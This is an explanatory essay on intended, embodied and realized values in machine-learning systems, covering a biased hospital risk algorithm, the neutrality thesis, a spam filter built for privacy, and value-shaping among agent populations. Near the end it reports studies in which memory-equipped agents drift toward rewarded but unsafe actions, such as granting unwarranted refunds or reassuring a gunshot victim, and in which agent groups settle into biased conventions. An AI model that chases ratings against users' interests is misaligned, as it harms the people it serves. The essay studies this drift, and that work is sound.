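# Intended, embodied and realized values in machine-learning systems

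## How values enter the design of a learning system

A machine-learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes largely from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote in advance. The people who build such a system usually want it to serve values such as health, safety or fair treatment, which are called its intended values. Its realized values are the good or bad it brings about when people use it. Philosophers of technology also speak of embodied values, which belong to the finished system itself. They disagree about whether a system that learned its behaviour from data can embody values its designers did not intend.

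Large health systems in the United States offer patients with complex health needs "high-risk care management", which provides dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use a commercial algorithm to score patients and help decide who gets one. The algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but its developers built it to predict medical costs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, because less money is spent on caring for Black patients than for equally ill White patients. The developers had left race out of the data, and nothing in the study suggests that anyone wanted this outcome.

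### What "the model's values" can mean

A value is something there is reason to favour, such as safety or fairness. A disvalue is something there is reason to oppose, such as injury or discrimination. "Reason" here means a good reason, one that would justify the attitude and not merely explain why somebody has it. *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, by Boaz Miller, adopts a principle from the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes: if something is valuable in some respect, people have reasons of a certain kind to respond to it positively, for example by wanting, admiring or protecting it. But having a reason to respond positively to something does not by itself make it valuable. A critic who is paid to praise a bad film has a reason to praise it, but the payment does not make the film any better.

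What there is reason to value differs from what people in fact value, which is a psychological question that a survey can settle. People value some things for bad reasons and overlook others that deserve their regard. If every hospital manager came to prefer patients who are cheap to treat, there would still be reason to favour equal care for equally sick people. A language model that imitates human writing may reproduce the writers' preferences, and an observer who records those preferences learns something about people's attitudes, but not whether those attitudes are justified. Heyndels (2023) adds in *Technology and Neutrality* that the noun "values" in "the values of autonomy, fairness and loyalty" refers to the things people can endorse, not to their act of endorsing them.

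Computer scientists also use the word "value" for any number a program stores or calculates. Risk scores and the adjustable numbers inside a model are values in this sense. In reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding it, a "value function" estimates how much reward the system will collect from a given situation onward. Calling these numbers values does not imply that anything is good or bad. A high number from the hospital algorithm meant that it predicted high spending on the patient. It would take a separate argument to show that spending is a fair measure of anything there is reason to favour.

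### From data to release

Building a learning system takes a series of choices, most of which a reasonable developer could have made differently. A choice bears on values if the alternatives would have affected people's health, safety or fair treatment differently, whether or not the developer was thinking of values.

Developers start with the data, deciding which records to collect and which columns to keep. For the hospital algorithm, they used a year of insurance claims, with patients' age and sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. They did not decide what those records would contain. Claims come from many separate dealings between patients, doctors and insurers, and an illness for which the patient never saw a doctor leaves no claim. Similarly, a company building a language model selects and filters the sources of its text, but the opinions in that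 text come from writers who mostly had no such use in mind.

In the kind of training used for the hospital algorithm, the developers next choose a label, the quantity that the model should learn to predict. Health has no single measure, so the developers used a patient's total medical expenditure in the following year as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing they cared about. The choice was understandable, because the care program existed partly to save money and cost was the usual label across the industry. But they could have chosen other labels, such as avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, or the number of a patient's active chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues think the choice of label may be the most important decision in the development of a prediction algorithm. Yet usually nobody chooses how the proxy will differ from the real target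 or whom the difference will hurt.

The training objective then fixes what counts as a good prediction. A model is a mathematical function: it takes an input x, here a patient's record, and returns an output f(x; θ), where θ stands for all its adjustable numbers, the parameters. Writing y for the label and n for the number of records, a common objective is the average squared error:

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)²

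Training adjusts the model to make L as small as possible. The formula for L affects how much each patient matters. Because it squares the errors, a $10,000 error on one patient counts as much as a hundred $1,000 errors, so patients whose costs are hard to predict get extra weight. It also counts every record equally, so a group with few records has little influence on the total. Developers can change both features. In a cancer test, for example, they can make a missed tumour count ten times as much as a false alarm, which makes their judgement about what matters explicit in the formula. More often, they use a standard formula because it is standard, and nobody considers how it weights errors.

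With the objective in place, a computer adjusts the parameters. The usual method is gradient descent. The computer works out the gradient, which is the direction of change in the parameters that would increase L fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η · ∇L(θ(old))

Here ∇L is the gradient and η is the size of the step. The computer repeats this until further steps bring little improvement. People choose the method, the step size and when to stop, but not the parameters, of which a large model has billions, or the regularities in the data that the model will end up relying on. One classifier of skin lesions came to rely on the rulers in its training photographs, because malignant lesions were more likely to have a ruler beside them. The hospital algorithm ranked Black patients lower without any instruction to do so, because its label was the cost of care. When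 two groups differ in what their care costs at the same level of illness, an accurate predictor of cost will reproduce the difference.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through a further stage called post-training, which shapes how they answer and act. In their first training, the label is the next piece of text, so nobody has to write labels, and the result is a program that continues a text plausibly. In post-training, developers collect model answers, or ask people or other models which of two answers is better, and train the model further towards the preferred kind. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on a scientific review of general-purpose AI, improvements in capability increasingly come from this stage. Developers also come closest to writing values down here, since somebody has to draft the guidelines for preferring one answer over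 another. The raters then interpret those guidelines case by case. Neither the raters nor the developers have settled how the model will treat a request unlike any the raters saw.

To evaluate a model, developers run it on records held back from training and compare its outputs with a standard they choose. If that standard is the training label, the evaluation will not reveal that the label is a bad one. The Society of Actuaries assessed the hospital algorithm and nine others of its type, all widely used, by how well they predicted cost. The hospital algorithm did well and showed little sign of racial bias by that measure, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. The disparity appeared only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings.

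Release adds instructions for use and a user interface to the model, so a system's effect on a value depends on a good deal besides the model's parameters. In the health system that the study examined, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for enrolment. If the score was above the 55th percentile, the patient's doctor received information from the medical record and a prompt to consider the program. Different cut-offs would have sent different people to the nurses, even with the same scores. Enrolment then depended on how hundreds of doctors reacted to the prompt and on administrative matters such as the site of the practice or whether the patient lived in a nursing home, so no single person decided the overall result. Makers of general-purpose models also add safeguards at release. The International AI Safety Report (2025) describes a strategy of defence in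 depth, in which developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that the failure of any one of them does less damage.

### The neutrality thesis

One may doubt that a model itself has anything to do with values if so much depends on the choices and circumstances around it. The neutrality thesis extends this doubt to all technology. It holds that artifacts contain no values, and that only people and what they do with artifacts are good or bad. The same knife can be used to feed a starving person or kill an innocent one. Joseph Pitt, the most explicit defender of the thesis, argues that if artifacts contained values in any but a trivial sense, we could observe them there, and we cannot. He imagines the blueprint of a road bridge whose planner supposedly kept it low for racist reasons. A reader asked to point to the racism could point only to the height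 of the arch above the road, and nothing in the drawing marks that number, or any other, as a human value. For Pitt, people value a state of affairs when they endorse it and that endorsement moves them to act, so values belong to people. He grants that engineers weigh costs against safety, but he thinks it trivial to call technology value-laden for that reason, since everyone who makes a decision weighs such considerations.

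The bridge example comes from Langdon Winner. His *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) argued that Robert Moses, New York's master builder of roads and parks, deliberately built some two hundred low overpasses on Long Island, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb. Buses could not pass under them, so Black New Yorkers who relied on buses could not reach the beaches. Historians dispute the story, and Miller accepts it only for the sake of argument. He first replies to Pitt that defining values as endorsements makes Pitt's thesis true by stipulation, since no object could ever hold one. Miller prefers to define a value as any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others as more desired or closer to how things ought to be. He then proposes that we may ascribe a value to an artifact if it has a function that bears on that value, needs certain physical features to perform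 the function well, and has those features for no other reasonable purpose. An example of the kind he has in mind is a city bench with bars that divide it into seats and so stop homeless people from lying down. He thinks the claim is not trivial because objects last, as Moses's overpasses did, staying low even after racial attitudes in America had changed a great deal.

Pitt's challenge applies easily to a trained model, which is a file of numbers that, unlike those on a blueprint, nobody chose one by one. Miller's method cannot settle the case of the hospital algorithm, because the cost label did have another reasonable justification. His point about durability is also weaker for software that its maker can retrain, although he notes that organisations are often afraid to replace old programs that nobody fully understands any more. Heyndels finds Miller's reply unconvincing for a different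 reason. A defender of neutrality can agree that a warning sign needs a certain shape and reflective paint to promote safety, and still insist that the metal and paint are neutral with respect to safety. Heyndels's own answer seems to me better for learned systems. To explain what makes something a hammer, let alone a good one, we have to say what it is for, because describing its mass and shape is not enough. Artifacts have functions that observers can discover, and some of these functions are harmful and unintended. Likewise, the parameters of the hospital algorithm mean little until we add that health systems use its output to choose patients.

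One can reject neutrality without calling the machine a moral agent, that is, a being that can act on intentions and answer for what it does. Some philosophers do move toward that view. Peter-Paul Verbeek holds that when one person shoots another, the agency lies in the gun and the shooter together, not in either alone. Pitt worries that such talk would let people blame their tools for their own choices. Miller answers that claiming neutrality also gives people an excuse, since arms dealers already plead that they merely sell neutral instruments. The argument against neutrality does not require an agent. The bar on the bench has no intentions, but it keeps people from sleeping there, and somebody installed it for that purpose. The hospital algorithm is no more blameworthy than the bar. The developers who chose cost as the label and the health systems that acted on the scores owe the patients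 an explanation.

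## Testing whether a system embodies a value

Someone who rejects the neutrality thesis still has to work out which values a particular artifact carries. The most developed definition is arguably that of Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, which Van de Poel restated in 2020 so that it would also cover AI systems. On this definition, an artifact x embodies a value V if three things are true:

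1. The designers designed x for V.
2. The use of x is conducive to V, which means that x tends to achieve or respect V when people use it properly and under normal conditions.
3. The use of x is conducive to V *because* the designers designed x for V.

The "because" rules out artifacts that serve V only by luck. Kroes and van de Poel require that designing for V be part of the explanation of why the artifact serves V. Suppose a car maker fits an airbag to protect passengers, but an error in the wiring plan means it never inflates. The car also has a heavy frame, which the maker chose because it was cheap, and the frame happens to protect passengers very well. The maker designed the car for safety and it is safe, but the effort to make it safe contributed nothing, so the car does not meet the condition.

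They also restrict V to final values, such as safety and well-being, which are worth having for their own sake. Usefulness alone does not qualify. A knife's cutting well gives a person a reason to pick it up only if she has a reason to cut, and that reason comes from the purpose of the cutting. By the same argument, a trained model's accuracy is not a value it embodies, although accuracy may help it serve a final value.

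In 2014, Kroes and van de Poel claimed that an artifact embodies a value if it meets the conditions, but a footnote left open whether it could embody the value without meeting them. In 2020, Van de Poel treated the conditions as necessary, so an artifact that fails any of them does not embody the value. This difference matters a great deal for learned systems, because a value that nobody intended is undecided under the 2014 version and ruled out under the 2020 version.

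### Why intentions and outcomes are not enough

A value belongs to an artifact only if the reasons for favouring the artifact lie in the artifact itself. A film critic who is paid to praise a film has a reason to praise it, but the reason comes from the payment rather than the film. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reasons problem. It also affects two simpler ways of testing a system for a value: asking the designers what they wanted, and waiting to see what the system does.

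For intended values, the reasons lie in the designers' minds. Good intentions may be a reason to think well of the designers, but not to rely on what they made.

With realized values, the reasons may lie in misuse or in an accident. Van de Poel's example is a self-driving car that causes a crash in which several people die. The crash alone does not show that the car is unsafe, since the circumstances may have been exceptional or somebody may have used the car in a way it was not meant for. Even if neither is true, one crash says little about a large fleet. Suppose that each trip carries a one in a hundred million chance of a fatal crash. The chance of at least one fatal crash in a hundred million trips is then

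1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)^(10⁸) ≈ 0.63,

so a very safe car will probably kill somebody once enough people use it. There is also a practical drawback to relying on realized values, which is that nobody can observe them until the system is in operation. A hospital or a regulator would usually like to know sooner.

An artifact can embody a value that its use fails to realize, much as a thing can have a capacity without exercising it. Kroes and van de Poel separate the features that generate a value from the surroundings that help or hinder it. They discuss a speed bump, which makes drivers slow down for the sake of traffic safety. If the organisers of a car race put the same bump on their track as a test of skill, the drivers will rightly take it as fast as they can. The bump still has the designed features that make for traffic safety on a residential street, but the race track prevents those features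 from having their effect.

### Three questions and their evidence

The definition becomes a usable procedure once one puts each of its parts as a question:

1. The design question: did the designers work to make the system serve V?
2. The use question: does the system serve V when people use it properly and under normal conditions?
3. The difference question: would the system have served V just as well without the choices that the designers made for the sake of V?

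The best evidence of whether a system was designed for a value is usually a document. Miller cites the design documents of a computer game for teaching girls to program, which list autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. He adds that the documents help an observer identify the values but are not where the values reside. A statement of values is not enough, however. Kroes and van de Poel take "designed for V" to mean, at a minimum, that the designers made efforts to give the artifact the capacity to serve V. It can also mean that they optimized the artifact for V, or that they tried to prevent uses that would destroy V. An investigator should therefore look for traces of effort, such as a written requirement, a cheaper option the team rejected, or a test the team ran and acted on. Without such records, she has to infer the intention from the product, and one feature can have many motives.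 A mail company may encrypt messages to protect its customers, to comply with a law or to keep competitors from reading them.

Pitt, the defender of neutrality, also objects that designers are not the only people who shape an artifact. Managers approve the design and usually change it, and others decide how to produce and market it. All of them have values, so if artifacts held values at all, Pitt argues, they would hold so many that nobody could tell them apart. The other two questions partly answer this objection, because they rule out every value that did not affect how the product works. A marketing director may have hoped that a game would promote gender equity, but her hope is irrelevant if nobody changed the game because of it. Pitt's objection still applies to some extent where two people wanted the same feature for different reasons and nobody wrote the reasons down.

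Kroes and van de Poel suggest two tests for the use question. One is to observe which values an artifact realizes in many settings and infer what it contributes to all of them. The other is to check what happens under proper use, which designers normally specify, or at least presuppose, in a use plan. For the second test, Kroes and van de Poel caution that proper use may realize somewhat different values in different places, and that designers can make success too easy by prescribing a use so eccentric that hardly anyone will follow it.

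A system that passes n independent and representative trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Three thousand clean trials are therefore compatible with one failure in every thousand uses, so a system that sorts millions of messages a day could pass them all and still fail thousands of times a day.

To answer the difference question, a tester compares the system with a version that lacks the choices made for V. If both versions serve V equally well, those choices probably contributed nothing, like the airbag. But the comparison can mislead when a system has a backup. If a car has two separate braking systems, each able to stop it, removing either one makes no difference to whether the car stops, yet the brakes still explain why it stops. A tester should therefore also remove all the choices made for V at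 once. Since Kroes and van de Poel ask only for a part of the explanation, the comparison is evidence for the link they have in mind and does not define it.

### The dike, the knife and the pacemaker

A sea dike easily passes the test for embodying safety. Its function is to keep the land behind it from flooding, and both the engineering requirements and the legal norms for dikes are based on the safety of the people who live there. Dikes do protect those people, as long as somebody maintains them and the sea stays within the limits the engineers planned for. On the difference question, the safety requirements determine the dike's height and strength, and a lower dike would let in more floods. A row of natural dunes may hold back the same sea equally well, but it embodies no value in this sense because nobody designed it.

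A bread knife can kill, but its designers made it to cut bread, and killing is not part of its use plan. Van de Poel concludes that the knife does not embody the disvalue of killing. The same reasoning applies to good effects. Cutting bread may contribute to somebody's health, but makers do not design ordinary knives for health, so the knives do not embody the value of health either.

Van de Poel bases his verdict on the design question. But the knife also fails the use question if only proper use counts, since stabbing someone is not a proper use of a bread knife. The case therefore does not establish by itself that a value must be intended in order to be embodied. Establishing that would require an artifact that regularly does harm when people use it exactly as they should, such as a recommender system that keeps steering its users towards falsehoods, and the same verdict is much harder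 to accept there. The designers' intentions still matter in the knife case, however, because what counts as proper use depends largely on the use plan they gave the knife.

For the badly designed pacemaker, the answer to the design question is yes, because its designers meant it to serve the well-being of heart patients and worked to that end. But the device is so poor that it fails to contribute to well-being, and may be more likely to kill patients than to save them. It therefore does not embody well-being, and the difference question does not arise. Kroes and van de Poel remark that we might still admire the designers' intentions while thinking little of their technical skill. To reach this verdict on a real pacemaker, an investigator would have to show that the design is at fault. One death could be due to a defective unit or a surgeon's mistake, but if correctly manufactured and implanted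 units keep failing, the fault is very likely in the design.

### A spam filter designed for privacy

Somebody designed the form of all three artifacts in advance. A trained system is harder to judge, even when its makers take a value seriously. A mail company might, for example, want its spam filter to protect privacy. The filter estimates the probability that a message is spam. To learn this, it needs a large number of messages that users have already marked as wanted or unwanted, and many of those are private letters. This conflict is common. Van Daalen, Jacquemin and colleagues (2025) observe in *A critique of current approaches to privacy in machine learning* that access to large datasets and the ease of collecting personal data have led to breakthroughs in machine learning but also raised new concerns about privacy.

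The company's engineers decide to add random noise during training, so that no single user's mail can have much influence on the finished filter. They use a standard known as differential privacy. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two collections of mail that are identical except that one of them includes a certain user's messages. The procedure meets the standard if, for every set S of possible trained filters,

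P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S),

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The engineers choose the number ε. If they set it at 0.1, including a user's mail can make any given result at most about 10.5 per cent likelier than it would have been otherwise. Someone who examines the finished filter will then learn very little about whether that user's letters were among the training data.

The evidence on the design question seems excellent, since the company's records would show the noise, the chosen ε and the accuracy that the engineers gave up for it. But "privacy" can mean several things here. A user may want the filter not to reveal what was in her emails. She may also want no employee to read them, or want protection from fraudulent messages that trick her into revealing her password. The noise addresses only the first. And the engineers designed only the training procedure, not the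 patterns in the mail that the filter came to rely on.

Such a pattern can do harm that the engineers never considered, even if the guarantee about the training data is sound. Suppose employees check the messages the filter is unsure about. Spam often advertises medicines, so the filter may learn to associate drug names with spam. It will then be unsure about many of the messages patients write to their doctors and relatives about medicines, and the employees will read an unusual amount of medical correspondence.

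The use question is difficult because it is unclear what counts as proper use and normal conditions. The company tells users to report spam, but people also report newsletters they once subscribed to and messages from former partners, and the filter learns from these reports too. Spammers keep changing their wording, and if the company retrains the filter every week in response, last week's tests were of a filter with different parameters. The company could also declare the filter unsuitable for confidential mail. The filter would then pass a test under "proper use" without protecting anybody. Kroes and van de Poel warn about eccentric use plans of this kind. The people who write to the company's customers have never seen a use plan, but their messages also pass through the filter.

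To answer the difference question, the engineers could train the filter with and without the noise and try to find out from each version whether particular messages were in the training data. Training involves chance, so they would have to repeat it several times to be sure that any difference came from the noise. If the noisy versions reveal less, the engineers' choice did protect the training data. But noise also makes a filter less accurate, which may leave more doubtful messages for employees to read. The same choice would then improve privacy in one sense and reduce it in another, and the company cannot determine by measurement how to weigh the two. It could fairly claim that the filter embodies the confidentiality of its training data, but it would need much more support to claim that the filter embodies privacy in general.

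### The distinction in published research

Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the distinction between intended, embodied and realized values in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, a scoping review, which maps how a field treats a topic. They searched the 2018 to 2025 proceedings of AIES and FAccT, two conferences on the ethics of AI, and found 241 articles that use the word "trustworthiness" outside the reference list. They removed six extended abstracts and screened the remaining 235, keeping articles that contribute to understanding the trustworthiness of an algorithmic system. They dropped literature reviews and articles that call for trustworthiness without defining, measuring or modelling it, which left 43 articles.

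To code the articles, the team first noted which values each one explicitly presents as intended, and then compared these with the values embodied and realized. Three researchers independently coded a quarter of the articles and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of codings on which two people agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Their average κ was 0.62, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no better than chance. After about two months of discussion and recoding it rose to 0.91. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how readily outsiders would arrive at the same codes, because the team reached the higher one by talking through its disagreements and correcting them.

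Transparency was the most common intended value, in 26 of the 43 articles, followed by fairness in 19, accountability in 12 and privacy in 8. Mehrotra and colleagues report a significant gap between these intentions and the values that systems embody and realize. Explanations of a model's output, for instance, may give users an unjustified belief that the model is trustworthy. The gap is plausible, but their evidence for it consists of examples, many of them about what "may" happen, and they don't count the systems that show it. Such a count would have been hard to make because only 9 of the 43 articles explicitly verify or validate anything, so there was little evidence for answering the use question about most of them.

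The review also uses the word "embodied" loosely. Its introduction follows Van de Poel and defines embodied values as those that designers have intentionally and successfully embedded in a system. Its description of the method doesn't mention success and defines them as values "integrated into" a system's "design and implementation". In the results, the context of deployment helps to shape embodied values, whereas in Van de Poel's scheme the particular context of use affects which values people realize. The results also equate the embodied value of certification labels for AI systems with how well the labels fulfil their purpose, which is a judgement of effectiveness and concerns the label more than the system that carries it.

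This looseness limits what one can conclude about the gap between intended and realized values. Mehrotra and colleagues attribute the gap to design flaws, unintended consequences and societal biases. If a design flaw prevents a system from serving fairness, the system never embodied fairness, as with the pacemaker, and its makers have to change the design. If people misuse a system that would otherwise treat everyone fairly, the system does embody fairness, and changing how people use it may be enough. The review does not count these two kinds of case separately, so it cannot show which is more common.

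## Applying the test to each part of an AI system

How well the spam filter protects privacy depends partly on the employees who read doubtful messages and on the rules the company gives them. Van de Poel therefore extends the test from single artifacts to sociotechnical systems. On his account, these systems consist of technical artifacts, human agents and institutions, and need all three to work. Institutions are the formal or informal social rules that regulate what people do. An AI system also contains artificial agents and technical norms. An artificial agent is a designed component that acts without step-by-step human direction, interacts with its surroundings and adapts to them. A technical norm is a rule, implemented in the system, that regulates artificial agents as institutions regulate people.

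Suppose an online shop has an assistant that handles refunds. A trained language model, bought from another company, talks to customers and decides on their claims using a written refund policy. A permission filter, an ordinary computer program, checks each of the model's actions before it takes effect. Staff handle the cases that the model passes on, and an old complaints rule requires them to reconsider any refusal that a customer disputes. The shop says this arrangement provides equal treatment, meaning that equally good claims get the same result.

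### Artifacts, institutions and people

The test for technical artifacts is the one that the dike passed and the pacemaker failed. Van de Poel treats an artifact as a physical structure together with its use plan, so two identical objects can embody different values if their use plans differ. The hospital algorithm is a technical artifact as long as its parameters stay fixed, because it then calculates scores without adapting. The shop's model is an artificial agent because it keeps notes on past conversations and acts on them.

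Van de Poel analyses institutions using a grammar from the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom. A full rule specifies whom it applies to, whether they may, must or must not act, what the action is, under which conditions, and what happens if they break the rule. The shop's complaints rule has all five elements. Staff must reconsider a refusal within five days of a complaint, or the shop pays the refund automatically. A norm, such as greeting one's neighbours, has no explicit sanction. A shared strategy, such as keeping to the right on a busy pavement, has no sanction and no "must". People follow it because it suits them and they expect others to do the same.

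An institution embodies a value V if it is conducive to V because somebody designed it for V. It is conducive to V if it would promote V when everyone concerned followed it under appropriate conditions. A complaints rule that staff ignore can therefore still embody a value, although it does not realize it. Van de Poel uses "designed" broadly. Nobody drafted the pavement strategy, but he counts it as designed for convenience because convenience is one reason people adopt it.

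The shop's staff may care a great deal about equal treatment, and a manager may have taught them to. Van de Poel nevertheless considers it a category mistake to say that they embody equal treatment, because an entity embodies a value as a result of design and nobody designed the staff. People have values and, since they can form intentions, can embed values in other things. When an employee decides on a claim, the complaints rule, the software and her own view of what is fair all influence her. Staff may therefore depart from their instructions, which is a risk for the system's designers, but they can also step in when something happens that the instructions do not cover.

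### Artificial agents and Moor's four kinds

Artificial agents can embody values because people design them, but according to Van de Poel they cannot embed values in anything else, because they have no intentions. Suppose the shop's model writes a new claim form. If a manager asked for a form that people with poor eyesight can read, and checked that they could read it, she designed the form for accessibility and used the model as a tool. If the model happened to use large type and nobody noticed, the form may help the same customers, but it does not embody accessibility.

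In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* (2023), Van de Poel distinguishes artificial agents from other artifacts by three properties. An artificial agent is autonomous because it can change how it operates without human interference. It is interactive because it acts on its surroundings and picks up signals from them. Autonomy and interactivity together make it adaptive, so its properties depend on its history as well as its design.

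Whether a particular agent embodies a value depends on how the value got there. The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent:

- Ethical impact agents have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch is one if it helps its owner to be on time for appointments.
- Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into their design. A cash machine checks that the customer has enough money and often limits daily withdrawals.
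- Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable solution when principles conflict.
- Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

Van de Poel holds that impact agents embody no values, because their effects do not come from deliberate design choices. His use of the term is narrower than Moor's, which includes agents with intended effects. Moor adds that one machine can be several kinds of agent at once. A watch designed for punctuality might well pass the design question. Implicit ethical agents embody values if the considerations built into them work.

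Whether an explicit agent embodies values depends on how it acquired its principles. Designers can work top-down by programming a moral theory or a set of values into the agent, which then typically embodies some of those values from the start. They can also work bottom-up and let the agent acquire its values from its surroundings. Moor also mentions this route, suggesting that ethical insight might come from training a neural network. Such an agent could become very good at recognising unfair treatment, but it embodies no values at first because its designers have not yet designed it for any particular one. What it learns later depends on what it encounters, so if the shop's assistant learned what is fair from ten years of staff decisions, it would probably learn the staff's prejudices too. Today's language models combine both routes, since developers write guidelines for post-training but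 not for the mass of text used in pre-training.

Explicit agents appeal to designers because an agent that represents a value might be able to uphold it in situations nobody foresaw. Van de Poel is sceptical, because nobody fully understands what human moral abilities consist of, and imitating them makes a system more complex, which tends to increase its unforeseen effects.

### Technical norms, written and emergent

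Designers can also regulate agents from outside. The shop's permission filter lets the model open only the record of the customer it is talking to, and blocks payments above 200 euros until a member of staff approves them. These norms work by physical causes alone, although they look like institutions when written down, as in "the assistant must not open other customers' records". The filter blocks a forbidden action whether or not the model "knows" of the rule, and it doesn't depend on any expectation or fear of punishment. Designers can therefore make an artificial agent obey a norm without exception, which nobody can do with people. They may still prefer a norm that the agent weighs against other considerations, for instance when they want it to obey a law that needs interpretation.

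A technical norm embodies V if humans designed it for V and its execution in the system is conducive to V. The limit on opening records embodies privacy if the shop introduced it to protect privacy and it does so. The payment limit protects the shop's money. Neither limit is meant to ensure that equally good claims get the same result. Van de Poel suggests that designers may sometimes do better to focus on technical norms than on the agents, which have received most of the attention in research.

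Designers write some technical norms into a system before it runs. Agents pick up others from their environment or develop them among themselves. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how agents can develop norms among themselves. They had groups of 24 agents, all running on the same language model, play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent received a record of its own last five interactions, and its instructions did not mention that it belonged to a group. Groups converged on a single letter with all four models tested, and did so by about the fifteenth round with every model except Llama 2, the least advanced.

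Any letter would have served equally well, but groups settled on some much more often than others. The preferences of individual agents did not fully explain this. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant preference among the ten letters on their first move, yet their groups favoured certain ones. To find the cause, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M and measured how an agent running on Llama 3.1 chose after each likely history. It picked M 50.8 per cent of the time on its first move and 48.7 per cent on its second, neither significantly different from half. On its third move, it picked M 56.3 per cent of the time, because it responded differently to mirror-image histories. After two failures in which its partners had played M and then Q, it switched to Q 45.1 per cent of the time, but with the letters swapped, it switched to M 84.8 per cent of the time.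 M therefore became more common, so agents met it more often in successful rounds and kept using it.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, repeated the game with eleven pairs of words, many of them about people. They simulated 1,000 runs for each pair, using choice probabilities extracted from four models. Interaction strengthened some of the agents' initial preferences, created new ones and reversed others. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay". Groups based on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", and groups based on GPT-4o and Llama on "his", although individual agents had started with almost the same preference. These models are now old, but *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports tests of three others, including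 GPT-5 mini, in which the majority's influence stayed the same or increased slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents.

The letter a group settles on in the naming game has no moral importance, but a norm that arises in the same way could. If the shop ran many copies of its assistant and let them share out the work, they might settle into answering short messages first, and customers who need more words to explain a problem would wait longer. The experimenters in the naming game designed the reward for matching pairs, but they did not design the agreement of the whole group or choose the letter. Similarly, nobody at the shop would have designed the order of the queue for equal treatment or any other value, so it would fail the design question regardless of whether its effects were good or bad.

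However, Van de Poel counts pedestrians' pavement strategy as designed, even though they did not draft it either. The difference is that pedestrians adopt their strategy for the sake of convenience, while artificial agents cannot adopt a norm for the sake of anything if they have no intentions. Someone who thinks artificial agents have even rudimentary intentions would have to reconsider the verdict on their norms. Even then, it would be hard to argue that the agents in the naming game chose M for the sake of a value, because they were pursuing points.

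Some researchers design only part of the process that produces norms. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents harvest a common resource, propose and vote on norms for harvesting it, and can punish one another. People designed the voting procedure, which may embody a value such as sustainability. They did not design the winning norm, but they could inspect it afterwards and keep it for the sake of that value, which would be a form of redesign. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method that leaves less to the agents. The researchers define the first norms and the direction in which norms should evolve, and agents that conform better are more likely to reproduce. If the researchers chose that direction for the sake of V, the resulting norms arguably meet the design condition, even though nobody wrote them.

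### How an agent disembodies a value

An artificial agent can also lose a value that its designers gave it. Van de Poel calls this disembodying. The agent embodied the value at first, but because of its own adaptations it is no longer conducive to that value in normal conditions.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, observed a change of this kind in a simulated customer-service agent. The agent stored past cases and their feedback in a memory, which it consulted when handling new requests. The simulation ran for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave the agent ten test queries every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. From then on, it associated refunds with high ratings.

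If the online shop had designed such an agent to treat customers equally, and the agent had at first done so, this would be a case of disembodying. One customer with a bad claim would be refused money in round 40, and another with the same claim would get it in round 70. Ten queries are a coarse measure, though, and the agent was simulated, so it had no real design history from which to establish what it originally embodied. The experiment is clearer evidence of how the loss can happen. It changed the agent's memory but not the model's parameters, so a tester who examined only the model would have found nothing wrong.

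Shao and colleagues also tested seven models on 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, giving the models a memory of past actions and feedback. No model acted unsafely without the memory, but with it, models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had worked before in more than 60 per cent of cases, against the interests of the user or the business. In one medical case, Gemini reassured a person with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. The researchers wrote the memories, so the figure indicates how easily a misleading history can sway a model, not how often such histories arise.

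Designers can limit how an agent adapts, or monitor it and redesign it when necessary. An agent that learned all its values bottom-up never embodied them, so it cannot disembody them in this sense, however badly it deteriorates. The people it serves may still be as badly off as if it had, so the fact that an agent hasn't disembodied any values doesn't show that it is safe.

### Judging the system as a whole

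Van de Poel offers two definitions for whole systems. The first is for a system designed in its entirety. Such a system embodies a value V if it is conducive to V because its designers designed it for V. "Conducive to V" means that V will be realized if the people and artificial agents in the system follow all the relevant institutions, technical norms and use plans. Not every component has to embody V, and the staff do not have to hold V as a personal value.

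Few AI systems have such a designer. The shop wrote its complaints rule years before it had an assistant, another company trained the model, and a contractor programmed the filter. Under the first definition, a system assembled this way could not embody any value, however carefully people designed its parts. Van de Poel therefore gives a second definition, under which the system embodies V if it is conducive to V because of components that somebody designed for V.

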